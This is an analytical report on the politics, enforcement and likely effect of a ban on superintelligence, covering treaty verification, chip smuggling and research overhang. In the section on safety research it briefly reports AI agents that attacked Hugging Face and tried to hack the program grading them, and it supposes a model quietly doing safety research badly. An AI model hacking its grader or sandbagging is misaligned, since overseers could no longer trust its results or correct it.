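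A different accident seems to have had more effect on Burnham. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attackers had used AI tools and that the world was at a "tipping point", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office in July, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* But the attack came at about the same time as a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could outpace human control, so it is hard to say which persuaded him.

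Even then he did not propose a ban. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. A company could satisfy all four and still build superintelligence if it could show that people would stay in control. The House of Commons committee on business and science went further than the prime minister by proposing a form of licensing. It asked for a bill in the next session to create a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

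The accidents created political will, but mostly for measures short of a ban. It is uncertain how much they created, because other things happened at the same time. OpenAI released a much more powerful model on the day Sanders announced his bill, and well-known researchers were giving alarming interviews.

It may take a scandal to make Congress move faster. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had a close relationship with a woman whom American officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. Within about a month, the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One measure being considered for the bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced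 chips to China.

These limits had several advantages over a ban on superintelligence. Members had already written the bills, and Congress passes a defence bill every year, so nobody needed to schedule a separate vote. Above all, the limits fitted a goal that both parties shared, staying ahead of China. A ban on superintelligence would ask many of the same legislators to give up that goal, or at least to trust that China would stop too.

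### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Casar and Sanders had said their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the bill, repeated the demand after the elections and asked for a ban and a pause "on day 1".

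The Democratic majorities are large but too small to pass a ban without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even if every Democrat supported the ban, it would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, assuming that everyone voted. Even with every Democrat, that would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

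Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, said that the bill was gaining momentum but that moderate Democrats had not yet committed to it. In early December, the leading proposals in Congress were safety standards, independent evaluation of the most advanced models and mandatory incident reporting. The Associated Press found no consensus even on those.

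The FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to Lau and colleagues, her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. If a bill about audits can lose its only Republican author, 11 Republican senators are unlikely to vote for a prohibition.

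There is also a dispute over who should write the law. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. This could delay any AI bill, especially an ambitious one, since a bill that creates a new department affects more committees.

Supporters have still made some progress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, and a few Republicans have introduced proposals to slow AI down. Potential candidates for president in 2028 have begun to publish plans for regulating AI. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Congress would not need a two-thirds majority if his successor favoured a ban. Unless Trump changes his mind, any American statute would therefore probably pass after that date.

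The prospects for an international agreement also depend heavily on him. He has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The United States and China agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI. The dialogue could show whether they have the same fears, but neither has committed to limiting what it builds. Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes both countries, will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. If the compact follows Burnham's four guardrails, it would not count as a ban even if it succeeded completely.

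### What polls can and cannot predict

Americans are worried about AI. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said that AI was developing "too fast". In an NBC exit poll at the midterms, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Neither question was about a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want licensing, higher taxes on AI companies, or just fewer new products. The NBC result combines AI with data centres, so it includes people who are mainly concerned about their electricity bills.

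The Future of Life Institute asked more directly in a survey of American adults published in October 2025. In it, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until someone has proven it safe and controllable, or should never build it. But the institute campaigns for a similar conditional prohibition, the figure combines two different answers, and respondents did not have to weigh the downsides. Support might well be lower if the question mentioned China or the stock market.

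Even strong public support often fails to produce a law. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. That rate is far above the 2% for all bills, largely because pollsters mostly ask about proposals already under debate. The 43% does not apply directly to a ban on superintelligence, which has less public support and faces a hostile president.

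In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze the production of nuclear weapons. Large majorities of Americans supported the freeze in polls. The House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it, and the freeze never became law. Yet President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles, and some historians give the movement part of the credit. Public pressure can lead to an agreement that campaigners did not ask for, which is a reason to include routes other than the one they propose when estimating the chance of a ban.

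### Could the politics change suddenly?

Governments sometimes act within weeks of an attack. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. In 1996, Australia's federal and state ministers agreed to ban most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles 12 days after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. Anyone who had estimated the chance of either measure a month earlier from the ordinary success rate of bills would have been badly wrong.

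Legislatures can pass a law faster when it has already been drafted. Officials had sought many of the Patriot Act's powers for years before it passed. Supporters of an AI ban have likewise prepared, and now have a full bill in each of two countries and a draft treaty. Even a bill with no chance of passing this year can therefore raise the probability of a ban later.

Opinion among politicians can also shift suddenly. Many may privately doubt the position that AI companies should be free to build whatever they like, but stay quiet until others speak. Phil Aroneanu, the director of Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that once that position breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". His job gives him a reason to be optimistic, but the mechanism is plausible. In the United States, Trump alone could set off such a shift, because many Republicans would probably follow him if he came to fear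 superintelligence.

One reason to doubt that a ban would be passed is that some disasters have not led to new laws, even when the public wanted them. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months after the shooting, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number it needed, although roughly nine in ten Americans supported it. A mass shooting had led to a ban in Australia, but in the United States opponents were better organised and the rules let a minority of senators block the proposal.

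A ban on superintelligence would face far richer opponents than the Patriot Act did. The Act gave the state new powers and took little from large companies, whereas a ban would stop the main project of some of the world's most valuable companies. Trump thinks the AI industry pushes up the stock market, so he would have to accept a fall in share prices to prevent a disaster that many of his allies do not believe in.

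The accident would also have to frighten legislators while leaving them able to act, and it would have to look like a loss of control. The attack on the benefits department frightened people, but the natural remedy for criminals who use AI tools is better computer security rather than a ban. The day after Burnham's warning, his AI minister advised citizens to open a second bank account.

A sudden shift is therefore possible, and a forecast that leaves it out will be too low. But it should raise the forecast by less than the historical examples suggest, because people remember the shocks that led to laws and forget most of those that didn't. The incidents of July 2026 have not led to a law so far.

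Any estimate also needs a deadline. A ban has to pass before somebody builds the system it forbids, and 2030 or the end of a president's term is only a convenient substitute for that date. If superintelligence is 30 years away, campaigners can lose many votes and still succeed. If it is three years away, a US ban would probably need either Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes, and the US would have to reach a separate agreement with China in the same three years.

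## Whether a ban would be enforced and would last

Once a ban is law, governments have to find violators and stop them, and how hard this is depends on who the violators are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) considers three kinds: a government with a secret project, a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and an academic with little money who continues the research out of conviction. A government enforcing a national ban would mostly be dealing with companies. They have offices, payrolls and lawyers, and they generally obey the law, so ordinary regulators and courts could handle much of the enforcement. Enforcing an international ban also requires catching governments that cheat, which creates most of the hard problems.

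Aaron Scher is also the first author of the MIRI draft treaty, which describes in some detail how inspectors would control chips and research, though little of that system exists yet.

### Finding the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of their main processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the supply of fast memory. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories produce all the main processors, few enough for inspectors to record everything that leaves them, though he called the number speculative. China also has an emerging supply chain, and inspectors could watch its factories only if the government let them in.

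Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making such chips. No authority does this today. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, Nvidia makes buyers of its high-end servers certify where they will use them and accept inspections. But local salespeople, who have an interest in the sale, often do the checking.

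Chips that buyers have already installed are harder to account for. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect anything below 100 to be quite hard to find. The treaty text nevertheless gives countries 120 days to register every set of chips above the limit of 16, although, according to an appendix, they are not expected to finish with the smallest sets until the second year.

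To find small sets of chips, governments would rely on owners to report themselves, sales records, payments to people who hand over their chips, and undercover officers who pose as buyers or sellers. Most owners are law-abiding companies, so this might work well against private violators. It would work much less well against a government that wants to hide some chips, because that government employs the police who are supposed to look for them. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

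### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors need to tell forbidden training runs from the permitted use of finished models (*inference*). They can currently do so because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while inference can run on small groups of chips that work almost independently. If inspectors allow only slow connections between the groups, the data centre can still serve customers but becomes very inefficient at training a large model. This works only until somebody invents a good way to train over slow connections.

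Inspectors could also have the owner declare which computations the chips had done, then repeat a small sample elsewhere to see whether the results matched. Ideally the chips would report their own activity, but a government that owns the chips can tamper with them, and Scher and colleagues expect secure reporting to take two to five more years to develop. Until then, their proposal relies on cameras and on-site inspectors. If inspectors still could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

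That last rule means the plan does not strictly depend on new technology. But applying the rule could require switching off a large data centre, which would interrupt services people use every day, so governments would be under pressure to accept weaker evidence instead.

### Checking on researchers

The restrictions on research are harder to check, because much of it needs little hardware. Scher reports that developers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every set of chips that small.

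The people are easier to track. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for everyone whose work matters. Inspectors could interview them and ask where they work now, and auditors could be stationed inside companies that used to build advanced models. The United States already keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

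Scher lists 28 methods, including a few that are not strictly verification, such as having leaders publicly declare that secret AI projects are a serious offence. Whistleblowing channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees would be easy to set up. Other methods, especially checks on what chips are doing, need substantial research first. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best for finding secret projects. For known companies, he prefers software that reads code and flags forbidden experiments, though inspectors would have to make sure it ran every time and nobody could trick it.

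Money encourages people to become informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposes a secret military laboratory takes a much greater risk than someone who exposes a bank, so the MIRI draft also offers asylum to informants and their families.

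Inspecting large data centres would provide another check. Methods that work in small experiments often fail at full scale, so a secret laboratory would eventually want to test its ideas on more chips. Inspectors at registered data centres could search the code of each training run for methods unknown before the ban. A secret laboratory could still invent such methods, but it would need enough hidden chips to use them.

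Much of this assumes that people do the research. Companies are trying to automate it, and Scher thinks AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of it by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and might have no disgruntled engineer who could talk to an inspector. Enforcement is therefore less likely the later a ban passes, and somebody who expects a ban in 2035 should give the second step a lower probability than somebody who expects one in 2027.

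### Stopping violators

If one member suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could request a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But the treaty's governing council must approve inspections by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Although the other would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, and both would keep spying, the right to inspect is weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

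The draft leaves penalties for individuals to national law. Its measures against countries start with sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those fail, members may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes in similar ways. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges with a computer worm called Stuxnet, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

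Such measures are credible against a small country but hardly against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and vetoes in the UN Security Council. The main restraint on those two would be the knowledge that if either is caught cheating, the other will start building again.

The table separates what exists from what somebody would still have to set up.

| Task | Exists in December 2026 | Proposed |
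|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Export licences, sellers' checks on buyers | A register of every AI chip from the factory onwards |
| Locate existing chips | Satellites, sales records, smuggling investigations | A duty to declare every set above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Check how people use chips | AI companies' own screening for some forbidden uses | On-site inspectors, slowed connections, chips that report securely |
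| Check on researchers | Intelligence agencies, general whistleblower laws | Interviews, auditors in companies, software that reviews code |
| Stop violators | Prosecution of smugglers, sanctions for other offences | Penalties for the training and research itself, agreed military measures |

### What chip smuggling reveals

The closest thing to a trial of chip tracking is the American effort, since 2022, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and large numbers of chips have still got through. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing a Bloomberg report of October 2026, says American officials believe that smugglers have brought more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China. A year earlier, Scher and colleagues put the number at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody has been counting them. If 115,000 H100s worked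 together at 40% of full speed, they would reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in about six hours.

Some of the smuggling methods were crude. In one case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of sending servers to China through other Asian countries. Someone used a hair dryer to peel the labels off real servers and stuck them on dummy servers for inspectors to find. Engadget says a Bangkok company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in this scheme, while GZERO Media gives $510 million for what seems to be the same case. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space it needed for the servers. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is no reason for suspicion. In a separate complaint, prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with the smugglers.

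Chinese companies also got computing power without smuggling, by renting it abroad. They lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it until November 2026. The replacement, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, covers rented computing power and adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. One of its thresholds works out to about 760 H100-equivalents, nearly 50 times the amount the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

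The US government permitted the largest flow of AI chips to China. It approved the sale of nearly 900,000 somewhat less advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. That is about eight times the number that officials think smugglers brought in, although some of the approved chips may not have arrived.

Enforcement has also been slow. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the government did not put it on a trade blacklist until November 2026, during the scandal over Jensen Huang.

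This record is discouraging, but it comes from export controls that China has no duty to help enforce. Chinese vendors can legally sell smuggled chips, and Chinese universities buy them on the public record. Under a treaty, China would have promised to stop such sales, and a public purchase would be evidence of a violation. The United States has also been ambivalent about its own controls and has approved 900,000 chips for sale. It might be more consistent if it feared superintelligence enough to have signed a treaty.

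A ban would also share other weaknesses of export controls. Companies would still earn money by selling to questionable customers, and inspectors would still take bribes. Mistakes would matter more, because export controls are useful if they slow a rival down, even when thousands of chips get through, whereas a ban on superintelligence can fail because of one hidden project.

In response to the scandal, Nvidia has promised to require a tracking tool at some AI data centres outside the United States. This is a small step towards the register a ban would need, but it depends on the seller and does not cover other makers' chips.

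### Why compute limits lose force

Even if inspectors found every large data centre, better training methods would weaken a fixed limit every year. To put a number on this, Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. To give the same protection as at the start, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to be divided by three each year:

limit after *t* years = 16 / 3^*t*

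| Years after the ban | Threefold yearly fall | Sixfold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

At the threefold rate, the limit falls below one H100 during the third year, and by the fourth a powerful gaming computer could reach it. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's homes, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

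The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range means the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, so the rate in the sixfold column is slightly above it. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

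An average rate may overstate what a small hidden laboratory gains. Scher cites a 2025 finding by Gundlach and colleagues that several of the most important innovations give a different benefit at small scale than at large scale. If most of the gains appear only in huge training runs, what a laboratory can do with 16 chips will grow more slowly than the table implies. But progress also sometimes comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump might not give inspectors the time to lower the limit that they would have if progress were steady.

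This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about them. But without them, the authorities would have to keep extending inspections to smaller and smaller machines. The draft also restricts the design of better AI chips, partly because efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide.

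Nobody knows how much a research ban would slow progress. Scher guesses informally that the effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, then at 10% the limit would take 30 years instead of three to fall from 16 to 0.6. That is probably too hopeful, since researchers duplicate much of each other's work, and losing 900 out of a thousand would slow progress by less than 90%. If the speed of progress varies with the square root of effort, the same fall would take about nine and a half years. Either way, the ban would give inspectors more time, but the limit would still have to be lowered eventually.

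### The civil-liberties objection

Enforcement on this scale would give governments considerable power over people who have done nothing wrong. Governments would track where researchers work, call them in for interviews and possibly install monitoring software on their computers. Other software might scan what the public types into AI systems for forbidden research. A government could use the same powers to harass critics or suppress legitimate science. Scher acknowledges this danger and says some of his 28 methods would require extremely careful implementation.

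Scher and colleagues reply that the present course threatens freedom more. If a company builds an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers, transparency and multinational control.

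The comparison with a company's superintelligence assumes that the system obeys its owners, which MIRI itself thinks developers are not on course to achieve. MIRI's better argument is that extinction is worse than surveillance, but this persuades only people who think extinction is a serious possibility. Multinational control is also a doubtful safeguard because one of the two governments in charge already imprisons dissidents and would gain an internationally approved reason to question its scientists.

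American courts might raise the objection too. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy is constitutional. A dispute in the 1990s over publishing encryption code also ended without a Supreme Court ruling. If judges struck down the restrictions on AI research but kept the compute limits, those limits would keep weakening at roughly the rates in the table.

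### Many violators, many years

A ban has to hold against every violator in every year, so the second step of the chain is itself a long series of steps. Suppose that a secret project needs three years to succeed and that inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it each year. It escapes with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If there are three such projects and each succeeds or fails independently, inspectors stop all three with probability 0.875³, or about 67%. The chance that at least one escapes is about 33%.

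The ban also has to survive politically. A war over Taiwan, an election, or the discovery that a rival has cheated could end it. If the chance of collapse is 5% a year, the ban has about a 77% chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵) and a 36% chance of lasting twenty (0.95²⁰). The MIRI draft has no end date, but it lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, provided the country first surrenders or disables its AI chips. A government that is leaving in order to build superintelligence is unlikely to do so, and the draft mentions that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suggests stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

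These calculations treat each year and each project as independent, but the real events are connected. A project that has stayed hidden for a year is probably good at hiding. Suppose that half of all secret projects are careless, with a 90% chance of detection each year, and half are well hidden, with a 10% chance. Inspectors still catch half of all projects in the first year. But 73% of the well-hidden projects go undetected for three years, so 36.5% of all projects escape, nearly three times the earlier figure.

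Detection can also become more likely as a project grows, which helps the inspectors. A project may begin with a few people and chips and then need a large data centre for its final training run. If the chances of detection in three successive years are 30%, 50% and 80%, only 7% of projects escape, although the average yearly chance is slightly above 50%.

Investigators who uncover one project may find others through a shared supplier or an engineer who talks. They may also have a blind spot that hides every project. These links can mean that the projects tend to escape or fail together. In the extreme case, all three always share the same fate, and the chance that at least one escapes falls from 33% to 12.5%, the same as for a single project. But news of a secret project in one country could also frighten a rival into starting its own, giving inspectors more projects to find.

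The risk of political collapse also changes over time. It may fall as companies move into other business and inspectors gain experience, or rise as training gets cheaper and more people are tempted to break the ban. Uncertainty about the risk also affects the estimate. If the yearly chance of collapse is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is 5%. The ban would have an 82% chance of lasting twenty years at the lower risk and a 15% chance at the higher, so its overall chance is about 48%. Applying the 5% average to every year gives about 36%, which is too low.

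### Why cheating might be rare

The three-project example assumes that three groups would try. Building superintelligence with anything like current methods takes many chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of skilled people. It also takes suppliers, builders and cooling technicians, who can see that something large is going on. The project has to stay secret for years, and any one of these people could expose it. Few organisations could attempt this, and the authorities already know of nearly all of them.

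A ban can also deter companies when detection is uncertain. With a 50% chance of detection each year, a company that starts a three-year project has an 87.5% chance of losing its investment and having its managers sent to prison. Most companies would not take that risk. If each of the three groups has only a one-in-five chance of starting a project, the probability that at least one project starts and escapes detection falls from 33% to about 7%.

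A government is harder to deter because its leaders don't expect to go to prison. Scher responds that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so a leader who understands this has nothing to gain from cheating, whereas cheating on a nuclear treaty gives a leader a usable weapon. Presumably more leaders would think this way in a world that had passed an international ban than do today. But a leader might still cheat if he believes that his own scientists can keep the system under control, and they may well tell him that they can.

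## Whether an enforced ban would avert catastrophe

Suppose that governments have passed a ban and are enforcing it. People who call such a ban effective may mean that nobody builds superintelligence while the law stands, or that the ban lasts long enough for researchers to solve the safety problems. Neither is quite enough. Nobody might build superintelligence for ten years, and humanity could still end up no safer. Researchers might find a solution that the first company to resume work doesn't bother to use. The chain therefore relies on a stricter meaning, which is that the total probability of catastrophe falls:

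risk reduction = P(catastrophe | no ban) − P(catastrophe | enforced ban)

The last factor in the chain, P(effective | passed and enforced), is the chance that this difference is greater than zero. The size of the difference matters too, since few people would want a global treaty that lowered the risk from 20% to 19.9%.

For example, suppose that the risk without a ban is 20%. Governments stop all development for ten years, learn little about safety, and then drop the ban when the political mood changes. Several countries race to build superintelligence with chips that have improved for ten years, and the risk is now 25%. The risk reduction is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, even though the ban prevented superintelligence while it lasted. A treaty can also lower the risk without preventing superintelligence. A secret project might build it in the treaty's fifth year but use safety methods that researchers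 had published in the first four, so that the risk is only 12%, eight percentage points lower than without the treaty.

Both probabilities have to cover the same long period. If the comparison covers only the next ten years, nearly any ban looks good, because delaying a catastrophe until year eleven counts as preventing it. The comparison also has to include harm that might result from a ban, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a plague that better AI would have stopped, although neither is a catastrophe in the sense used so far.

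### Where the ban does not apply

Scher and colleagues expect an American halt to gain about six months. They think a joint halt by the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years before the next country caught up, if nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

Amodei's figure for the American lead is similar or somewhat longer. He wrote in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is an executive's judgement, and the gap is difficult to measure because companies do not release everything they have. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, recalls in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it was so good at cyberattacks. Comparing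 only public models that month would therefore have underestimated the American lead.

Stopping companies with a six-month lead would delay superintelligence by six months only if the followers kept moving at the leaders' speed, and they might not. Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Chinese companies gain much from distillation, they would slow down once American companies had nothing newer to copy. But they would speed up if American researchers and investors moved to where the work was still legal.

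This movement of a forbidden activity to places outside the ban is called *displacement*. In a scenario Belrose described in 2023, the researchers who care least about safety would leave first, or stay at home and work remotely for foreign laboratories. Illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad. Governments outside the ban would try to attract AI companies, seeing a chance to leap ahead.

A national ban reduces the total risk of catastrophe only if the work it displaces to other countries adds less risk than the ban removes. Suppose the total risk is 20%, with American projects contributing 15 percentage points and everyone else contributing five. A perfectly enforced American ban removes the 15 points. If displaced work adds eight points elsewhere, the total falls to 13%. If it adds 16, because the new developers take fewer precautions, the total rises to 21% and the ban has made catastrophe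 more likely.

A small version of this may have occurred among companies in the autumn of 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models in about a month while Anthropic was delaying its next model. Google would probably have released them even without the delay, but the delay at least did not make Google wait.

Supporters of a ban reply that displaced projects would need chips, and that the United States and its allies control most of the supply. For this reason Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, insists that an American ban must come with an international policy to prevent and deter development elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that refuse. The rented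 data centres in Malaysia are a reason to be cautious about this forecast.

There are a few signs that developers would accept a ban that bound everyone. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. The chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, according to the podcast host in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Such statements are easy to make, and Hassabis's condition is the hard part to meet. Still, they suggest that some developers race because they expect others to, and a treaty could change that expectation.

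A worldwide ban could gain much more time, even if it limited only training compute. Suppose that without a ban, the largest training runs would use 4.5 times as much compute each year, roughly the pace of recent years, and that better methods make each operation three times as productive each year. Effective compute would then grow 13.5-fold a year. If the ban froze training compute, better methods alone would take about 2.4 years to produce the same growth, so a system that was five years away would be almost twelve years away. The delay would be shorter if AI systems sped up the search for better methods.

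### Can researchers study safety without stronger models?

Belrose's main argument against a pause is that safety research would stall and untested speculation would become orthodoxy. Researchers learn to make AI safe the way engineers learn most things, by building a system, watching it go wrong and correcting it. During a pause they could experiment only on existing systems. The strongest in 2023 was GPT-4, which Belrose considered fairly well aligned already, so there was not much left to learn from it.

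As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 (2020), when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory and ran toy experiments, which Belrose thought did little good and may have misled people. MIRI, which led much of this work, later said it had failed.

The claim that researchers have little left to learn from existing models is less plausible now than it was in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that slowing down made little sense then. He compares studying the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because they could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. But he thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 sacrificed themselves for the success of their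 group and tried to hack the program grading them. Researchers could work for years on why they did so without training anything stronger.

Lessons from these models may not carry over to superintelligence. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this point in a podcast debate with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Ball argued that somebody has to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. But if researchers can learn so little from present models, then developers who carry on without a ban will have to learn from the dangerous system itself. Belrose's answer is that each model will be only slightly stronger than the last, so lessons will carry over one step at a time. This works only if the steps are small and researchers have time to study each model before the next, which is an argument for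 some limit on speed.

A newer form of the objection concerns AI systems that do safety research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith writes that human researchers are too few and too slow, so a lot depends on automating their work. A ban that stopped companies from building better AI would also stop them from building better automated safety researchers. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name, replies that time still matters when AI systems do all the work. Suppose they do research ten times as fast as people. If they speed up work on capabilities and safety equally, safety researchers are no better placed than before. But if the law stops only the work on capabilities, a two-year delay allows as much safety research as people would do in 20 years.

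Such a law would have to distinguish safety work from capabilities work. Anthropic tries to do this by exempting safety work from its 14-day wait, but nobody outside the company enforces that rule. The distinction is also hard to draw because a technique that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful. For this reason, Belrose thought alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable.

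It is also unclear how good the automated researchers are. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, so AI can evidently do much of the engineering that safety experiments require. But writing code is different from judging whether a system smarter than its makers is deceiving them, and a badly aligned model might deliberately do that part of the research badly. If people have to check the results, their speed still limits how much a ban of a given length can achieve.

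### What happens when the ban ends

Chips may keep getting better during a ban on training, and people may keep having ideas. If the ban then ends suddenly, developers can use all these advances at once, and AI may improve more in a few months than it otherwise would in years. Researchers call the unused advances an *overhang*. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same improvement spread over a decade, because nobody gets to study the systems in between. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such jumps.

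Belrose calculated the part that comes from hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Better methods could add far more. If they kept cutting the necessary compute to a third each year, they would contribute a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, over a ten-year ban. The table shows how much further a dollar of computing would go at the end of such a ban, depending on what else the law restricts.

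| Ten-year ban on large training runs | Factor from chips | Factor from methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and research continue | 16 | 59,000 | About 940,000 |
| Research slows to a tenth of its pace | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| Research slows and chip design stops | 1 | 3 | 3 |

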